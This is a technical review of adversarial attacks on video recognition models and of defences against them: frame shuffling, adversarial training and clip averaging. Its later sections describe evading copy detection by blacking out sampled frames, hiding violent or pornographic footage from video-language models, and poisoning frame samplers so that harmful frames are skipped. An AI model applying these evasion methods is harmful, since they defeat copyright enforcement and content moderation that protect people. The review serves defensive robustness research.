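One way to find key frames is to leave out each frame in turn. *TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) describes how the attack in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) does this. The attacker removes one frame, scores it by how the classification changes, and repeats this for every other frame. The highest-scoring frames become the key frames. This avoids trying every combination, of which there are 1,820 for four frames out of 16, but Haghjooei and Rezghi object that it ignores how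 frames interact. If two frames show nearly the same thing, each may look dispensable because the other is still there, although removing both would change the label.

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to select frames by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021), the program's reward comes from the network under attack. Ramesh Babu and colleagues built a program that selects or rejects each frame based on the frame itself, a summary of the whole video and a memory of the frames before it. The program is rewarded for selecting few frames, selecting frames that represent the whole video well, and lowering the network's confidence in its original label.

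Haghjooei and Rezghi compared attacks of both kinds with two attacks that change every frame. They used 16-frame clips and C3D, the 3D network that Tran and colleagues introduced in 2014. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for UCF101 and the second is for HMDB-51, a set of 7,000 videos showing 51 actions. The number of frames follows from how many pixel values each attack could change.

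| Attack | Frames changed | Fooling rate | Average queries per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out frames | 2 / 4 | 97.5% / 99.2% | 53,596 / 5,948 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 / 6 | 86.9% / 96.3% | 4,474 / 3,329 |
| All frames, separate pixels | 16 / 16 | 87.0% / 95.0% | 71,480 / 68,584 |
| All frames, TenAd | 16 / 16 | 98.1% / 99.2% | 22 / 22 |

TenAd builds its perturbation by multiplying four short lists of numbers, one each for the rows, columns, colours and frames. This leaves 243 numbers to find, compared with 602,112 when every pixel value in the clip can change separately. TenAd does not select frames, yet it needs the fewest queries by far, which suggests that simplifying the perturbation can save more queries than finding the right frames. However, its altered videos scored only about 0.4 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, which is hard to reconcile with the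 claim that the changes are imperceptible.

Results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report that leaving out frames fooled C3D on only 30% of UCF101 videos, compared with 97.5% in the other comparison. Their limit of 10,000 queries may explain much of the gap, because the attack used 53,596 on average in the other comparison. Some of the query averages in their table also exceed the limit, and the perturbation sizes for two different networks on HMDB-51 are identical to three decimals in all three versions of their attack, which looks like a copying error.

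On SlowFast, Ramesh Babu and colleagues report success rates of 86% to 94% on UCF101 with 419 to 935 queries per video, depending on the kind of distortion. They also tested the effects of selecting frames and selecting regions within a frame. The attack took 136 queries when it selected only regions, 149 when it selected only frames, and 110 when it did both. In this test, adding frame selection to region selection reduced the number of queries by only about a fifth.

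An attacker who cannot compute gradients could also search for weak positions instead of key frames. The random-noise scan of 100 clips takes about as many queries as the reinforcement learning attack used on a single HMDB-51 video, and the attacker could reuse the scan's result on every later video. This would only help against a network with fixed weak positions, and C3D may not have any, because its first pooling layer does not pool over time.

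### Content or position?

If weakness depends on a frame's content, a weak frame should stay weak wherever it falls in the clip, whereas if weakness depends on position, the same frame should become strong or weak as it moves. Both content and position can matter at once. In I3D, for example, position could determine which eight frames are heavy, and content could determine which of those eight is weakest in a particular video.

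Key-frame attacks do not separate the effect of a frame's content from the effect of its position. They score each frame only at its original position, so a high score for frame 7 could mean that it shows the decisive moment or that I3D gives that position a large weight. Deleting a frame makes this worse because every later frame moves one position earlier and changes phase, and the score then includes the effect of those shifts. Replacing the frame with a blank one avoids them.

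The best evidence that a frame's content matters concerns motion. *FeatureFool* (2025) describes an attack that takes the frame with the most motion and turns the features a network extracts from it into a perturbation. Choosing the frame by motion worked better than choosing it at random. But the chosen frame only supplies the pattern for the perturbation, so the result does not show that frames with a lot of motion are easier to attack.

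The evidence that position matters is stronger for I3D and SlowFast. The single-frame scan shows a four-frame pattern. Hwang and colleagues also added one finished universal perturbation, with ε = 48, to each position in turn, using the same videos each time. It worked best at the same vulnerable positions. This test somewhat favours the heavy frames, because the perturbation came from a heavy frame and so matched the filter weights there.

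However, these averages do not show how much content matters within a single video. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) comes closer to testing this by comparing the perturbations computed for the same frame in two overlapping clips that started at different times. The perturbation a frame needed depended on its position in the clip. However, the paper compared the perturbations' patterns, not how easily they fooled the network.

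Existing experiments may already contain part of the answer. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) compared its method of choosing a frame with an exhaustive search, which attacked every frame of 100 UCF101 videos separately and kept the one with the highest loss in each video. I3D was one of the three networks. If only content mattered, each of the four phases should supply the highest-loss frame in about 25 of the 100 videos, give or take nine. A count of 60 for one phase would be clear evidence that position matters. The same count could be made for the frames that Ramesh Babu and colleagues' program selected on SlowFast. The SlowFast weights came from a library that Hwang and colleagues also used.

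A cleaner test shifts the clip one frame at a time. It uses four 32-frame clips cut from 35 consecutive frames, starting at frames 1, 2, 3 and 4. The frames are numbered at the rate the network reads them. Frames 4 to 32 appear in all four clips, and each passes through all four phases. The table shows frame 20 in each clip.

| Clip starts at | Position of frame 20 | Summed weight size in I3D | Enters SlowFast's slow branch |
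|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 20 | 0.01 | No |
| Frame 2 | 19 | 0.11 | No |
| Frame 3 | 18 | 0.03 | No |
| Frame 4 | 17 | 0.02 | Yes |

If a frame's vulnerability depends on its position in the clip, frame 20 should be easy to attack in I3D only when the clip starts at frame 2, and in SlowFast only when it starts at frame 4. If it depends on the frame's content, frame 20 should be about equally easy to attack in all four clips, since they share at least 29 of their 32 frames. The test should include only videos that the network labels correctly from all four starting points.

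For each frame, the average over the four clips measures the effect of its content, and the differences between the clips measure the effect of its position. With I-FGSM at one ε, 100 videos would take 384,000 gradient computations per network, a tenth of what the original scan needed. Random noise would take 12,800 runs and no gradients. Because it would rarely fool the network, the change in the loss would be a better measure than the number of wrong labels.

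## Defences that reorder frames or retrain the network

If a perturbation works because it sits at a heavily used position, moving it elsewhere in the clip should make it ineffective. Hwang and colleagues built a defence on this idea in their paper on shuffling (2021, revised 2023). The defence randomly reorders the frames before the network classifies them, and it needs no retraining. The results also test the structural explanation. If that explanation is right, moving a single perturbed frame should make it harmless in I3D and SlowFast, where a frame's influence depends on its position, but not in a network that uses its frames evenly.

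### Why unaltered clips survive

The defence is useful only if the networks still recognise a clip with its frames reordered. Hwang and colleagues tested this on the 1,900 clips that all four of their networks classify correctly.

In the harshest test, where each clip was a single repeated frame, I3D still classified 69.1% of clips correctly, SlowFast 69.4%, ir-CSN 62.3% and X3D 67.4%. Shuffling all the frames lowered accuracy less than repeating one frame did, and scrambling rows of pixels lowered it far more than shuffling frames did.

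The networks seem to rely mostly on what is in the picture. They recognised a clip of someone riding a horse at a horse farm in all 100 random frame orders. They did much worse on a clip of someone eating chips, which showed little more than a hand and a wooden wall. Hwang and colleagues then trained a small network on artificial eight-frame videos of a shape moving across a background. When the eight classes differed only in the direction of movement, accuracy under full shuffling was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

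Shuffling may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly partly because many Kinetics clips contain a frame that identifies the action on its own. The loss could be much larger for actions that differ mainly in direction, such as opening and closing a door. The 1,900 clips are also the easier ones, since the set includes only clips that all four networks classified correctly.

### Perturbations that lose their place

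Perturbations are much more sensitive to reordering. An I-FGSM attack on every frame, with ε = 4, reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Hwang and colleagues then made clips that each repeated a single perturbed frame from the attacked video. Accuracy rose to 61.1% for I3D, 60.4% for SlowFast and 52.9% for ir-CSN, only 8 to 9 points below the accuracy on clips that repeated a single unperturbed frame. For X3D it rose to 45.9%, 21.5 points below.

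Freezing a clip also removes any frame-to-frame changes in the perturbation, which could instead explain the recovery. To check this, the team computed each frame's perturbation independently and added them all at once. This attack was at most 3.5 points weaker than the joint attack. The perturbations therefore need little coordination, but each has to fit its own frame position.

This isn't yet evidence that strides are the cause, because perturbations for ir-CSN also lose most of their effect when moved, even though ir-CSN has no repeating pattern of weak frames. A perturbation can depend on its position even in a network where no position is especially weak.

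### The shuffling algorithm

The algorithm has two settings. The range, $h_1$, is the furthest a frame can move, and the block length, $h_2$, is the number of consecutive frames that stay together. It fills the new clip from start to end. At position *t*, it picks a random starting frame at most $h_1$ frames away from *t*, but never *t* itself. It copies $h_2$ consecutive frames from there, moves forward $h_2$ positions and repeats.

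The table shows one possible outcome for a 12-frame clip with the settings chosen for I3D (a range of 3 and a block length of 4).

| Positions to fill | Possible starting frames | Frame drawn | Frames copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5–8 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 9–12 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Frames 4 to 7 now appear twice and frames 1, 2, 11 and 12 have disappeared, so this is not a shuffle in the usual sense. I3D's heavy positions, 3, 7 and 11, now hold frames 5, 6 and 9. Frames 3 and 7 have moved to lighter positions, and frame 11 has dropped out.

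The range matters most for SlowFast. A perturbation in a slow-branch position still works if it moves exactly four positions, because it lands in another slow-branch position. Hwang and colleagues therefore keep the range below 4, using a range of 2 with blocks of 2. The range of 3 for I3D likewise prevents frames from moving to another position of the same phase.

In ir-CSN and X3D, perturbations still work at nearby positions, so the defence has to move frames further. It uses a range of 16 for both networks, moving frames in blocks of 2 for ir-CSN and one at a time for X3D.

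The defence shuffles each clip ten times and combines the ten predictions, but this is only slightly more accurate than shuffling once. Against the attack on every frame, I3D scored 92.2% with one shuffle and 94.1% with ten.

### Moving a single perturbed frame

The one frame attack in this test used ε = 8. The last column describes an attacker who knows about the defence.

| Network | Unaltered clips, shuffled | One frame attack, no defence | One frame attack, shuffled | One frame attack adapted to shuffling |
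|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.4% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 3.3% | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 9.9% | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.7% | 48.3% | 16.9% |

For I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, shuffling removes nearly all the damage. Doubling ε to 16 hardly changes the results.

But the algorithm can also drop the perturbed frame, and then the recovery is not evidence about the effect of its position. The published settings allow an estimate of how often this happens. The next table assumes that the attack hit each network's most vulnerable frame, as in the original paper. The similar fooling rates suggest that it did. For X3D, the estimate is the same whichever frame was attacked.

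| Network and perturbed frame | Shuffles that still contain the frame | Where it can land |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, frame 31 | 44% | 28 or 32 |
| SlowFast, frame 29 | 81% | 27, 28, 30 or 31 |
| ir-CSN, frame 1 | 29% | Odd positions from 3 to 17 |
| X3D, any frame | 64% | Any other position |

The SlowFast result is the best evidence for the structural explanation. In about four shuffles out of five, the perturbed frame is still in the clip but can't move to a position that feeds the slow branch directly, and accuracy is within half a point of that for unaltered clips. X3D is a rough control, because the perturbed frame is present less often but still lowers accuracy a lot. Moving the frame is therefore not enough by itself, but it helps when the new position has much less influence.

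I3D fits too, though less clearly. Frame 31 is missing from more than half of the shuffles. When present, it is in position 28, one of the least influential, or position 32, which probably has no influence.

The ir-CSN result is weak evidence about the effect of position, because seven in ten shuffles contain no perturbed frame. A fairer test would perturb a middle frame, since the algorithm drops those less often.

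### An attacker who expects the shuffle

A random defence can look strong simply because the attacker prepared for a different input. To allow for this, Hwang and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random versions of the defence:

$$\nabla_X\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[J(s(X),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_X J(s_m(X),y)$$

Here $s_m$ is the *m*-th random shuffle and *M* is the number of shuffles. The attacker doesn't need to know which shuffle the network will use, because the perturbation only has to work on most of them.

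Against one perturbed frame, the defence mostly held for three of the networks, with accuracies of 96.9%, 85.8% and 82.0%, but largely failed for X3D, at 16.9%. In SlowFast, an attack tuned to use a frame that does not enter the slow branch directly lowered accuracy by about 10 points, which suggests that the network relies heavily on its slow frames.

However, the attack may not have been as strong as it could be. Hwang and colleagues don't say which frame the attack perturbed. If it was again frame 31 in I3D, averaging gradients could achieve very little, because the shuffle never puts this frame in a heavy position. Frames that were light before the shuffle are better targets. For example, frame 30 moves to position 27 or 31, both heavy, in four out of nine shuffles.

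By perturbing a few more frames, an attacker could be sure of hitting a weak position in every shuffle. The last block of I3D's 32-frame clip can start only at frame 26, 27 or 28, so position 31, the weakest, always receives frame 28, 29 or 30. Perturbing those three frames would be enough. In SlowFast, position 29 always receives frame 27, 28, 30 or 31, so perturbing those four would be enough.

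Hwang and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also did not test shuffling against their own four-frame universal attack, which places a perturbation at every phase. Their tests covered attacks on one frame, attacks on every frame, and the flickering attack.

The defence collapsed when the adaptive attacker could perturb every frame, even at the smaller ε of 4.

| Network | All frames, no defence | All frames, shuffled | All frames, adapted to shuffling |
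|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

If every frame carries a suitable perturbation, the heavy positions will receive one whatever order the frames are in. The attacker can also use the same pattern in every frame, so that shuffling leaves the perturbation unchanged. Without a defence, such a constant pattern reduced accuracy to 17.9% for I3D and to between 8.3% and 27.5% for the other networks. The adaptive flickering attack was weaker and left accuracy at 55% to 61%, probably because it can change only the overall colour of each frame.

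Uneven frame use can explain why changing one particular frame does so much damage, but not why video networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations in general. Shuffling removes the advantage of attacking the heavy frames in I3D and SlowFast, but both networks still fail on almost every clip when the attacker can change all the frames.

### Later tests of shuffling

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the collapse in an independent test of shuffling on SlowFast and a non-local network, using about 100 videos each from UCF101 and Kinetics-400. Against PGD, an attack closely related to I-FGSM, accuracy was 74% to 86% when the attacker did not know about the shuffling. Accuracy fell to 4% to 13% when the attacker knew, and to 3% to 6% when the attacker also averaged over the randomness.

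The temporal translation attack (TT) limited accuracy to between 4% and 13% despite the shuffling, and the attacker didn't need to know about the defence. TT pools gradients over several versions of the input, so its perturbations depend less on exact timing. Shuffling thus protects against perturbations tied to one exact arrangement of frames, but an attacker may avoid that dependence for reasons unrelated to the defence.

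Jiang and colleagues instead clean the clip first, using a model trained to generate video from noise. Their results show how hard it is to evaluate such a defence. On both networks and both datasets, accuracy was higher against a PGD attack adapted to the defence than against one that ignored it. On SlowFast with UCF101, for example, accuracy was 90.1% against the adaptive attack and 75.2% against the other. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the attack that ignores it, so these figures suggest that the adaptive attack was not working properly. A different adaptive attack, designed for this type of defence, lowered accuracy to between 63% and 89%.

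*VCR-Bench*, which adapts its attacks to the defence where it can, found almost no benefit from shuffling. Under I-FGSM with ε = 8, its networks averaged 5.3% accuracy with shuffling and 5.2% without. *FMVP* (2026), which describes another way to clean clips, criticises earlier video defences for relying on ad hoc changes or heavy randomness. The criticism is fair when the attacker can change the whole clip, but the whole-clip results don't contradict the earlier single-frame results.

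A temporal median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of that pixel's values across neighbouring frames. If a pixel has the values 100, 108 and 101 in three successive frames, and the 108 comes from a perturbation, the filter outputs 101. It should remove most of a one-frame perturbation wherever the picture is still. *VCR-Bench* tested such a filter, but none of its 14 attacks is confined to one frame, so the results could understate how well the filter works. Under I-FGSM, accuracy with the filter was 3.8%, lower than with no defence.

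### Training on perturbed clips

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the input. At each training step, an attack perturbs the clips and the network then learns to classify them correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ J\big(F_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here *F* is the network, θ its weights and δ the perturbation. The inner attack usually needs several gradient computations per training step, so using this method on video takes a lot of compute.

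Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, reduced the inner attack to one step. Training with only a one-step attack tends to produce networks that fail against stronger attacks, so they split each clip into a blurred version and its fine detail, shifted the detail by a few frames, and recombined the two. They also mixed the fine detail with that of other videos, and trained the network to give similar predictions for mildly and strongly altered clips.

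The table shows their results for an 18-layer 3D network. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered clips, then accuracy under AutoAttack (a combination of several attacks) with ε = 16.

| Training | UCF101 | HMDB-51 | Training time, UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% / 0.8% | 37.9% / 1.3% | Not given |
| Adversarial, several steps | 42.5% / 24.5% | 15.7% / 10.6% | 102 minutes |
| Adversarial, one step with altered detail | 44.5% / 31.3% | 36.9% / 25.4% | 40 minutes |

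Unlike shuffling, retraining helps against attacks that change every frame, but most attacked clips still get the wrong label. Some of the paper's other figures are hard to accept. With several-step training on HMDB-51, accuracy rose from 15.7% on unaltered clips to 26.4% under PGD with ε = 10, although an attack should not make a network more accurate.

The paper did not measure single-frame robustness by position. Its closest tests are two attacks that choose frames by their influence and the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues. Under the sparse attack, accuracy on UCF101 was 1.7% with ordinary training and 34.2% with the new method. So the new method also helps against attacks that concentrate on certain frames, but we can't tell from an average over clips whether any weak positions remain.

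The same lead author and several colleagues extended this work in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) to networks in which a router chooses between several smaller networks, called experts. The inner attack gives each frame its own step size, based on the frames' gradients. This change alone lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 22.1% to 18.8% at ε = 8, so treating frames differently gave the attacker a small advantage, at least in this network.

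Nobody tested single frames here either. But the method already computes each frame's gradient size, and the team used SlowFast as one of its expert networks. Averaging the gradient sizes by frame position over many clips would show whether the slow-branch frames still stand out after training.

There is no strong reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to even out the frames. Training against an attack on every frame pushes down the sum of all the frame influences, however it is divided. A one-frame attacker can exploit only the largest influence, so the matching form of training would be

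$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{i}\ \max_{|\delta(i)|\le\epsilon}\ J\big(F_\theta(X+\delta(i)),\,y\big),$$

where δ(*i*) changes only frame *i*. This gives the network a direct reason to reduce its heaviest frame.

I3D could even out its use of frames without a new layout. If its first filter had weights in the proportions 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, each frame shared by two windows would receive a total weight of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the frames in between.

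This correction is only possible if training can change the first layer. *FrameShield* (2025) describes adversarial training for systems that look for unusual events in video, some of which use a fixed network such as I3D to process the frames. The retrained systems lost a good deal of accuracy on unaltered videos and gained little robustness. *FrameShield* notes that the fixed part cannot adapt to the perturbations. For the same reason, retraining the rest of the system would not remove any uneven use of frames in I3D's first layers.

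### Averaging over several clips

Video networks often classify several clips from the same video and average the predictions. Feichtenhofer and colleagues, for example, sample ten clips when they test SlowFast. Averaging is mainly meant to improve accuracy, but it should also help against a one-frame attack.

Suppose ten clips, each covering 64 source frames, are spread evenly over a ten-second video of 300 frames. Each source frame then lies within at most three clips, and some of those may skip it because they read only every second frame. If three clips gave the same wrong label with full confidence, that label would average 30% across the ten clips. The correct label would still win if the other seven clips gave it an average probability above 43%.

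Averaging protects a video against one altered frame, but an attacker who knows where the clips are can still attack it by perturbing one heavy frame in each. That takes about ten of the 300 frames, or 3%, the same share as one frame in a clip of 32.

These are calculations, not test results. The single-frame scan attacked one clip at a time, and *VCR-Bench* combines clip predictions into one label per video but does not include a one-frame attack.

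Averaging over clips that start at four successive frames, instead of at distant points, would also even out frame use, because each shared frame passes through all four phases. In I3D, this would have the same effect on the weights as a four-frame blur without smearing fast movements, but it would take four times the computation.

If a frame is weak because of its position, this averaging should flatten the four-frame pattern in I3D and SlowFast and lower their highest fooling rates. It should have much less effect on ir-CSN, where a frame away from the ends has nearly the same influence at all four positions.

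## Uneven frame use in transformers and in systems that sample frames

Video transformers cut a clip into small blocks instead of sliding overlapping filters along it. They convert each block into a list of numbers called a token, then combine the tokens through attention, which lets every token draw on every other. If early strides cause the weak frames in I3D, a transformer's weak frames should depend on how it cuts the blocks. Other systems use frames even more unevenly, because they discard most of them before a network processes any.

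### Blocks that do not overlap

Image transformers cut a 224×224 picture into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. *Rethinking Video ViTs* (2022) describes two ways of extending this to video. TimeSformer, an early video transformer, cuts up each frame separately, while ViViT uses blocks that span 2 or 4 frames. Non-overlapping blocks are still the norm, according to *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026).

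Longer blocks reduce computation. A 32-frame clip gives 6,272 tokens with single frames, 3,136 with blocks of two and 1,568 with blocks of four. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the block length cuts the number of pairs to a quarter.

*ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) points out that this way of making tokens is a 3D convolution. Its temporal kernel and stride both equal the block length, so it covers each frame exactly once, without the uneven overlap of other strided layers. However, the clip length must be a multiple of the block length. With blocks of three, a 32-frame clip would lose its last two frames.

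Even coverage does not guarantee equal influence. For a block of two frames, let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the weights for the first and second frame. The token for block *b* is

$$z_b=E_1x_{2b-1}+E_2x_{2b}.$$

If $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this token, the two frames receive the gradients $E_1^{\top}g_b$ and $E_2^{\top}g_b$. Both gradients contain the same $g_b$, so any fixed difference between them must come from the weights. If the weights in $E_1$ are typically three times as large as those in $E_2$, odd-numbered frames have about 75% of the influence and even-numbered frames 25%. As in I3D, later layers cannot restore what the weights have suppressed.

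### How the weights start out

ViViT starts from a network trained on still images, which has filter weights for only one frame. Arnab and colleagues tried two ways of setting the weights for a block of several frames. Inflation, the method I3D uses, copies the image filter to every frame in the block and divides the weights by the number of frames. Central-frame initialisation puts the whole filter on one frame and sets the weights for the others to zero.

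Both initialisations have the same total weight but divide it differently. In a block of four, inflation gives each frame a quarter of the influence, while central-frame initialisation gives one frame all of it. In a 32-frame clip, each such frame has 12.5% of the total influence, compared with about 8% for a heavy frame in the trained I3D. Arnab and colleagues place the filter at half the block length, rounded down. If the code counts positions from 0, as most code does, the filter falls on the second frame in a block of two and the third in a block of four. With blocks of four, the heavy frames would then be 3, 7, 11 and so on, the same as in I3D.

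The central-frame version was the most accurate on Kinetics-400. All four versions in the table turn a 32-frame clip into the same number of tokens.

| How ViViT reads the clip | Starting weights within each group of four frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 8 of the 32 frames | One frame read, three skipped | 78.5% |
| Blocks of four, random weights | Random | 73.2% |
| Blocks of four, inflation | Equal | 77.6% |
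| Blocks of four, central frame | All on one frame | 79.2% |

At the start of training, the central-frame version behaves like the version that reads 8 frames. Learning weights for the other 24 frames raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so using one frame in four was nearly as accurate on this dataset. This small gain doesn't show how uneven the trained weights are, since a frame that adds little to accuracy could still be useful to an attacker.

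The initial imbalance may last because all positions in the block receive similar training updates. The update for each position is proportional to the pixels of the frame at that position, and neighbouring frames look alike, so the gap between positions should close slowly. However, this argument may be unreliable, because it also implies that I3D's first filters should have stayed nearly equal if they started out equal, as inflation would make them, and they became unequal.

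Arnab and colleagues report neither the trained weights nor any attack. They released models, though, so someone could add up the weight sizes at each position without processing any videos. The inflated version would be more informative because its blocks need no padding. If its weights also became lopsided, padding could not be the reason.

Attention could also favour some blocks over others, because the network learns a separate position code for each token. ViViT starts with the same codes at every time step, but training can change them. One simpler variant classifies the clip from an equally weighted average of the results for all time steps. It reached 75.8% on Kinetics-400, compared with 78.8% for the same design with attention over time. On Epic Kitchens, which contains cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view, the gap was 4.9 points.

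### What tests of transformers have measured

As of October 2026, there is no known measurement of how a frame's position affects its influence on a video transformer's output. Existing studies compare whole networks, tasks or kinds of disturbance.

An early comparison, *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022), found that two transformers, MViT and TimeSformer, generally withstood increasingly severe disturbances better than convolutional networks did. *Can't Fool Me* (Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu, 2021) is more relevant to how influence is divided over time, because the researchers regularised a transformer's temporal attention during training. The model's score on adversarial videos rose from 72.9% to 91%, while simpler forms of adversarial training reached 82%. This suggests that temporal attention affects robustness, but an overall score cannot show which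 frame positions were weak.

In the newer results of *VCR-Bench*, the two families overlap: attacks succeeded 55% to 77% of the time against the convolutional networks and about 50% to 73% of the time against the transformers. Attacks succeeded 66% of the time against TimeSformer, even though each of its blocks contains only one frame and so cannot have an imbalance within it. The published comparison does not include I3D, SlowFast or ir-CSN, the networks with known frame profiles.

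Video foundation models are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. In *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), Lu, Yu and colleagues attacked systems built on such models using only the openly available encoder, the part that turns video into features. They perturbed the whole clip with ε = 8. On THUMOS'14, the detection scores of three action-detection systems that used the encoder unchanged fell from about 50 to below 0.5. The score of a fourth, which used an encoder retrained for its own task, fell from 53.2 to 4.1.

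Lu and colleagues report results by task and by model, but not influence by frame. Their attack uses separate features over time. Adding a term that pushed the features of neighbouring frames apart lowered the average score only from 11.0 to 9.9, while a term that compared the altered features with the originals frame by frame lowered it to 4.0. Every system that reuses an encoder unchanged also inherits its block weights, so if those weights give more influence to every second frame, the same is true in all of these systems.

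All the experts in the mixture-of-experts study by Wang and colleagues are convolutional networks, so the study does not test transformers. At ε = 8, attacking the router and the experts together lowered accuracy to 5.0%, compared with 22.1% under an ordinary attack.

This study does not report influence by frame either. To set the step size for each frame, its attack divides a base step by

$$1+\log\left(1+\sqrt{V_t}\right),$$

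where $V_t$ is a running total of the gradient sizes up to frame *t*, with earlier frames counting less. A frame with a total of 100 gets a step about half as large as one with a total of 1. The attack therefore moves more cautiously where the gradients are large, so its success is not evidence that heavy frames make better targets.

A noise scan of 100 clips would take little compute and would be a good first test. If the weights within blocks matter, the scan should find a pattern that repeats every two or four frames in ViViT, depending on the version, and no such pattern in TimeSformer.

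### One frame per second

Video copy detection looks for reused footage, usually to enforce copyright. *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (Fojcik and Syga, 2025) examines the winning system from a 2023 competition run by Meta. The system reads one frame from each second of video, so at 25 frames per second it ignores 96% of the frames.

Fojcik and Syga blacked out the middle frame of each second of video, which is the frame the system reads. For comparison, they blacked out each frame at random with a probability of 1 in 25 or 1 in 10. They measured micro-average precision, a score that reaches 1 when the system ranks every true copy above every false match.

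| Frames the system reads | No attack | Random, 1 in 25 | Random, 1 in 10 | Middle frame of each second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per second | 0.9343 | 0.8788 | 0.8674 | 0.3705 |
| By content, light smoothing | 0.9300 | 0.8807 | 0.8747 | 0.8835 |
| By content, stronger smoothing | 0.9261 | 0.8549 | 0.8555 | 0.8577 |

The targeted attack lowered the winning system's score by 60%. The milder random attack, which blacks out about as many frames at 25 frames per second, lowered it by 6%. The heavier random attack, with two and a half times as many black frames, lowered it by 7%. The damage therefore came from where the black frames fell rather than how many there were.

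The remedy is to choose frames by their content. Fojcik and Syga measured how much each frame differs from the one before, smoothed the resulting curve, and selected the frames midway between its peaks. A black frame creates its own peak, so the selected frames fall away from it. Selecting frames at the peaks would instead pick out the black frames. In a test of that version with light smoothing, the score under the targeted attack also fell to 0.3705. The identical value could be a copying error, or both systems may have read the same black frames.

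The new rule loses little accuracy and uses fewer frames. With light smoothing, it selected 17 of the 719 frames in an example video, where one frame per second would give about 30. The system processed 2.39 videos per second instead of 1.58. When Fojcik and Syga sped up the videos by half, the content-based score did not change, but the fixed grid selected different moments and its score fell to 0.8709.

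However, the targeted attack was designed against the old rule. An attacker who knows the new rule could compute the same curve and look for changes that make the rule fail, which Fojcik and Syga did not test. Their attack also replaces whole frames with black, a far larger change than the adversarial perturbations in the single-frame scan. They call the attack imperceptible but report no test of whether viewers notice it.

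### Video-language models

Models that answer questions about videos usually process only a small sample of the frames. They often take 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that were typical of the field. With 16 frames from a two-minute video, neighbouring samples are eight seconds apart.

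An attacker trying to fool a copy detection system wants to alter the frames it reads, but someone trying to get unwanted material past a moderation system benefits from the frames it skips. Cao and colleagues replaced a few seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic footage and asked the models to describe the result. On average, each model failed to mention the footage in 93% to 100% of cases.

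Sparse sampling explains only part of the omission rate. If samples are *g* seconds apart and a segment lasts *L* seconds, with *L* shorter than *g*, a randomly placed segment contains a sampled frame with probability *L*/*g*. For a four-second segment and samples eight seconds apart, skipped frames alone would produce an omission rate of about 50%, far below the measured rate. When Cao and colleagues tested videos with the material in every frame, the models still left it out in 71% to 100% of cases.

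In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish omission, in which the system never samples the relevant frames, from suppression, in which it samples them but the model loses the information, for example when compressing each frame into fewer tokens. They tested eleven defences that clean the sampled frames, across five models, five attacks and three kinds of content. In most of the 825 combinations, the models detected the content in fewer than 10% of cases.

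A defence that works only on sampled frames cannot recover a frame the sampler skipped. VideoPure, the diffusion-based cleaning method of Jiang and colleagues, failed under sparse sampling because it relies on smooth movement from one frame to the next, which frames several seconds apart do not have.

Choosing frames by content helps less here than in copy detection. Some samplers drop frames that look too similar, and others use a model to rank frames by their relevance to the user's question. An attacker can mislead that model. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small perturbation that makes the unwanted frames look irrelevant, so the sampler skips them. Average success rates were between 84% and 97%.

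### Fixed grids with and without learned weights

Strided convolutions, block embeddings and fixed-rate samplers all impose a grid on the video that an attacker can work out in advance. They differ in how much the grid alone determines which frames are weak points.

| System | Fixed by the design | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | Pattern repeats every 4 frames | Which frames are heavy, and how heavy |
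| Transformer with blocks of two or four | Any pattern within blocks repeats every 2 or 4 frames | Whether there is a pattern, and which frames are heavy |
| SlowFast | Every fourth frame enters the slow branch | How much the slow branch counts |
| One frame per second | Which frames count at all | How the system uses the frames it reads |

The copy-detection result therefore supports the structural explanation in its simplest form. The skipped frames don't count because the sampling rule leaves them out, regardless of any learned weights. The explanation is less certain for I3D, where the grid produces a strong pattern only if the network learns unequal weights. It is even less certain for transformers, whose trained block weights could turn out to be nearly equal.

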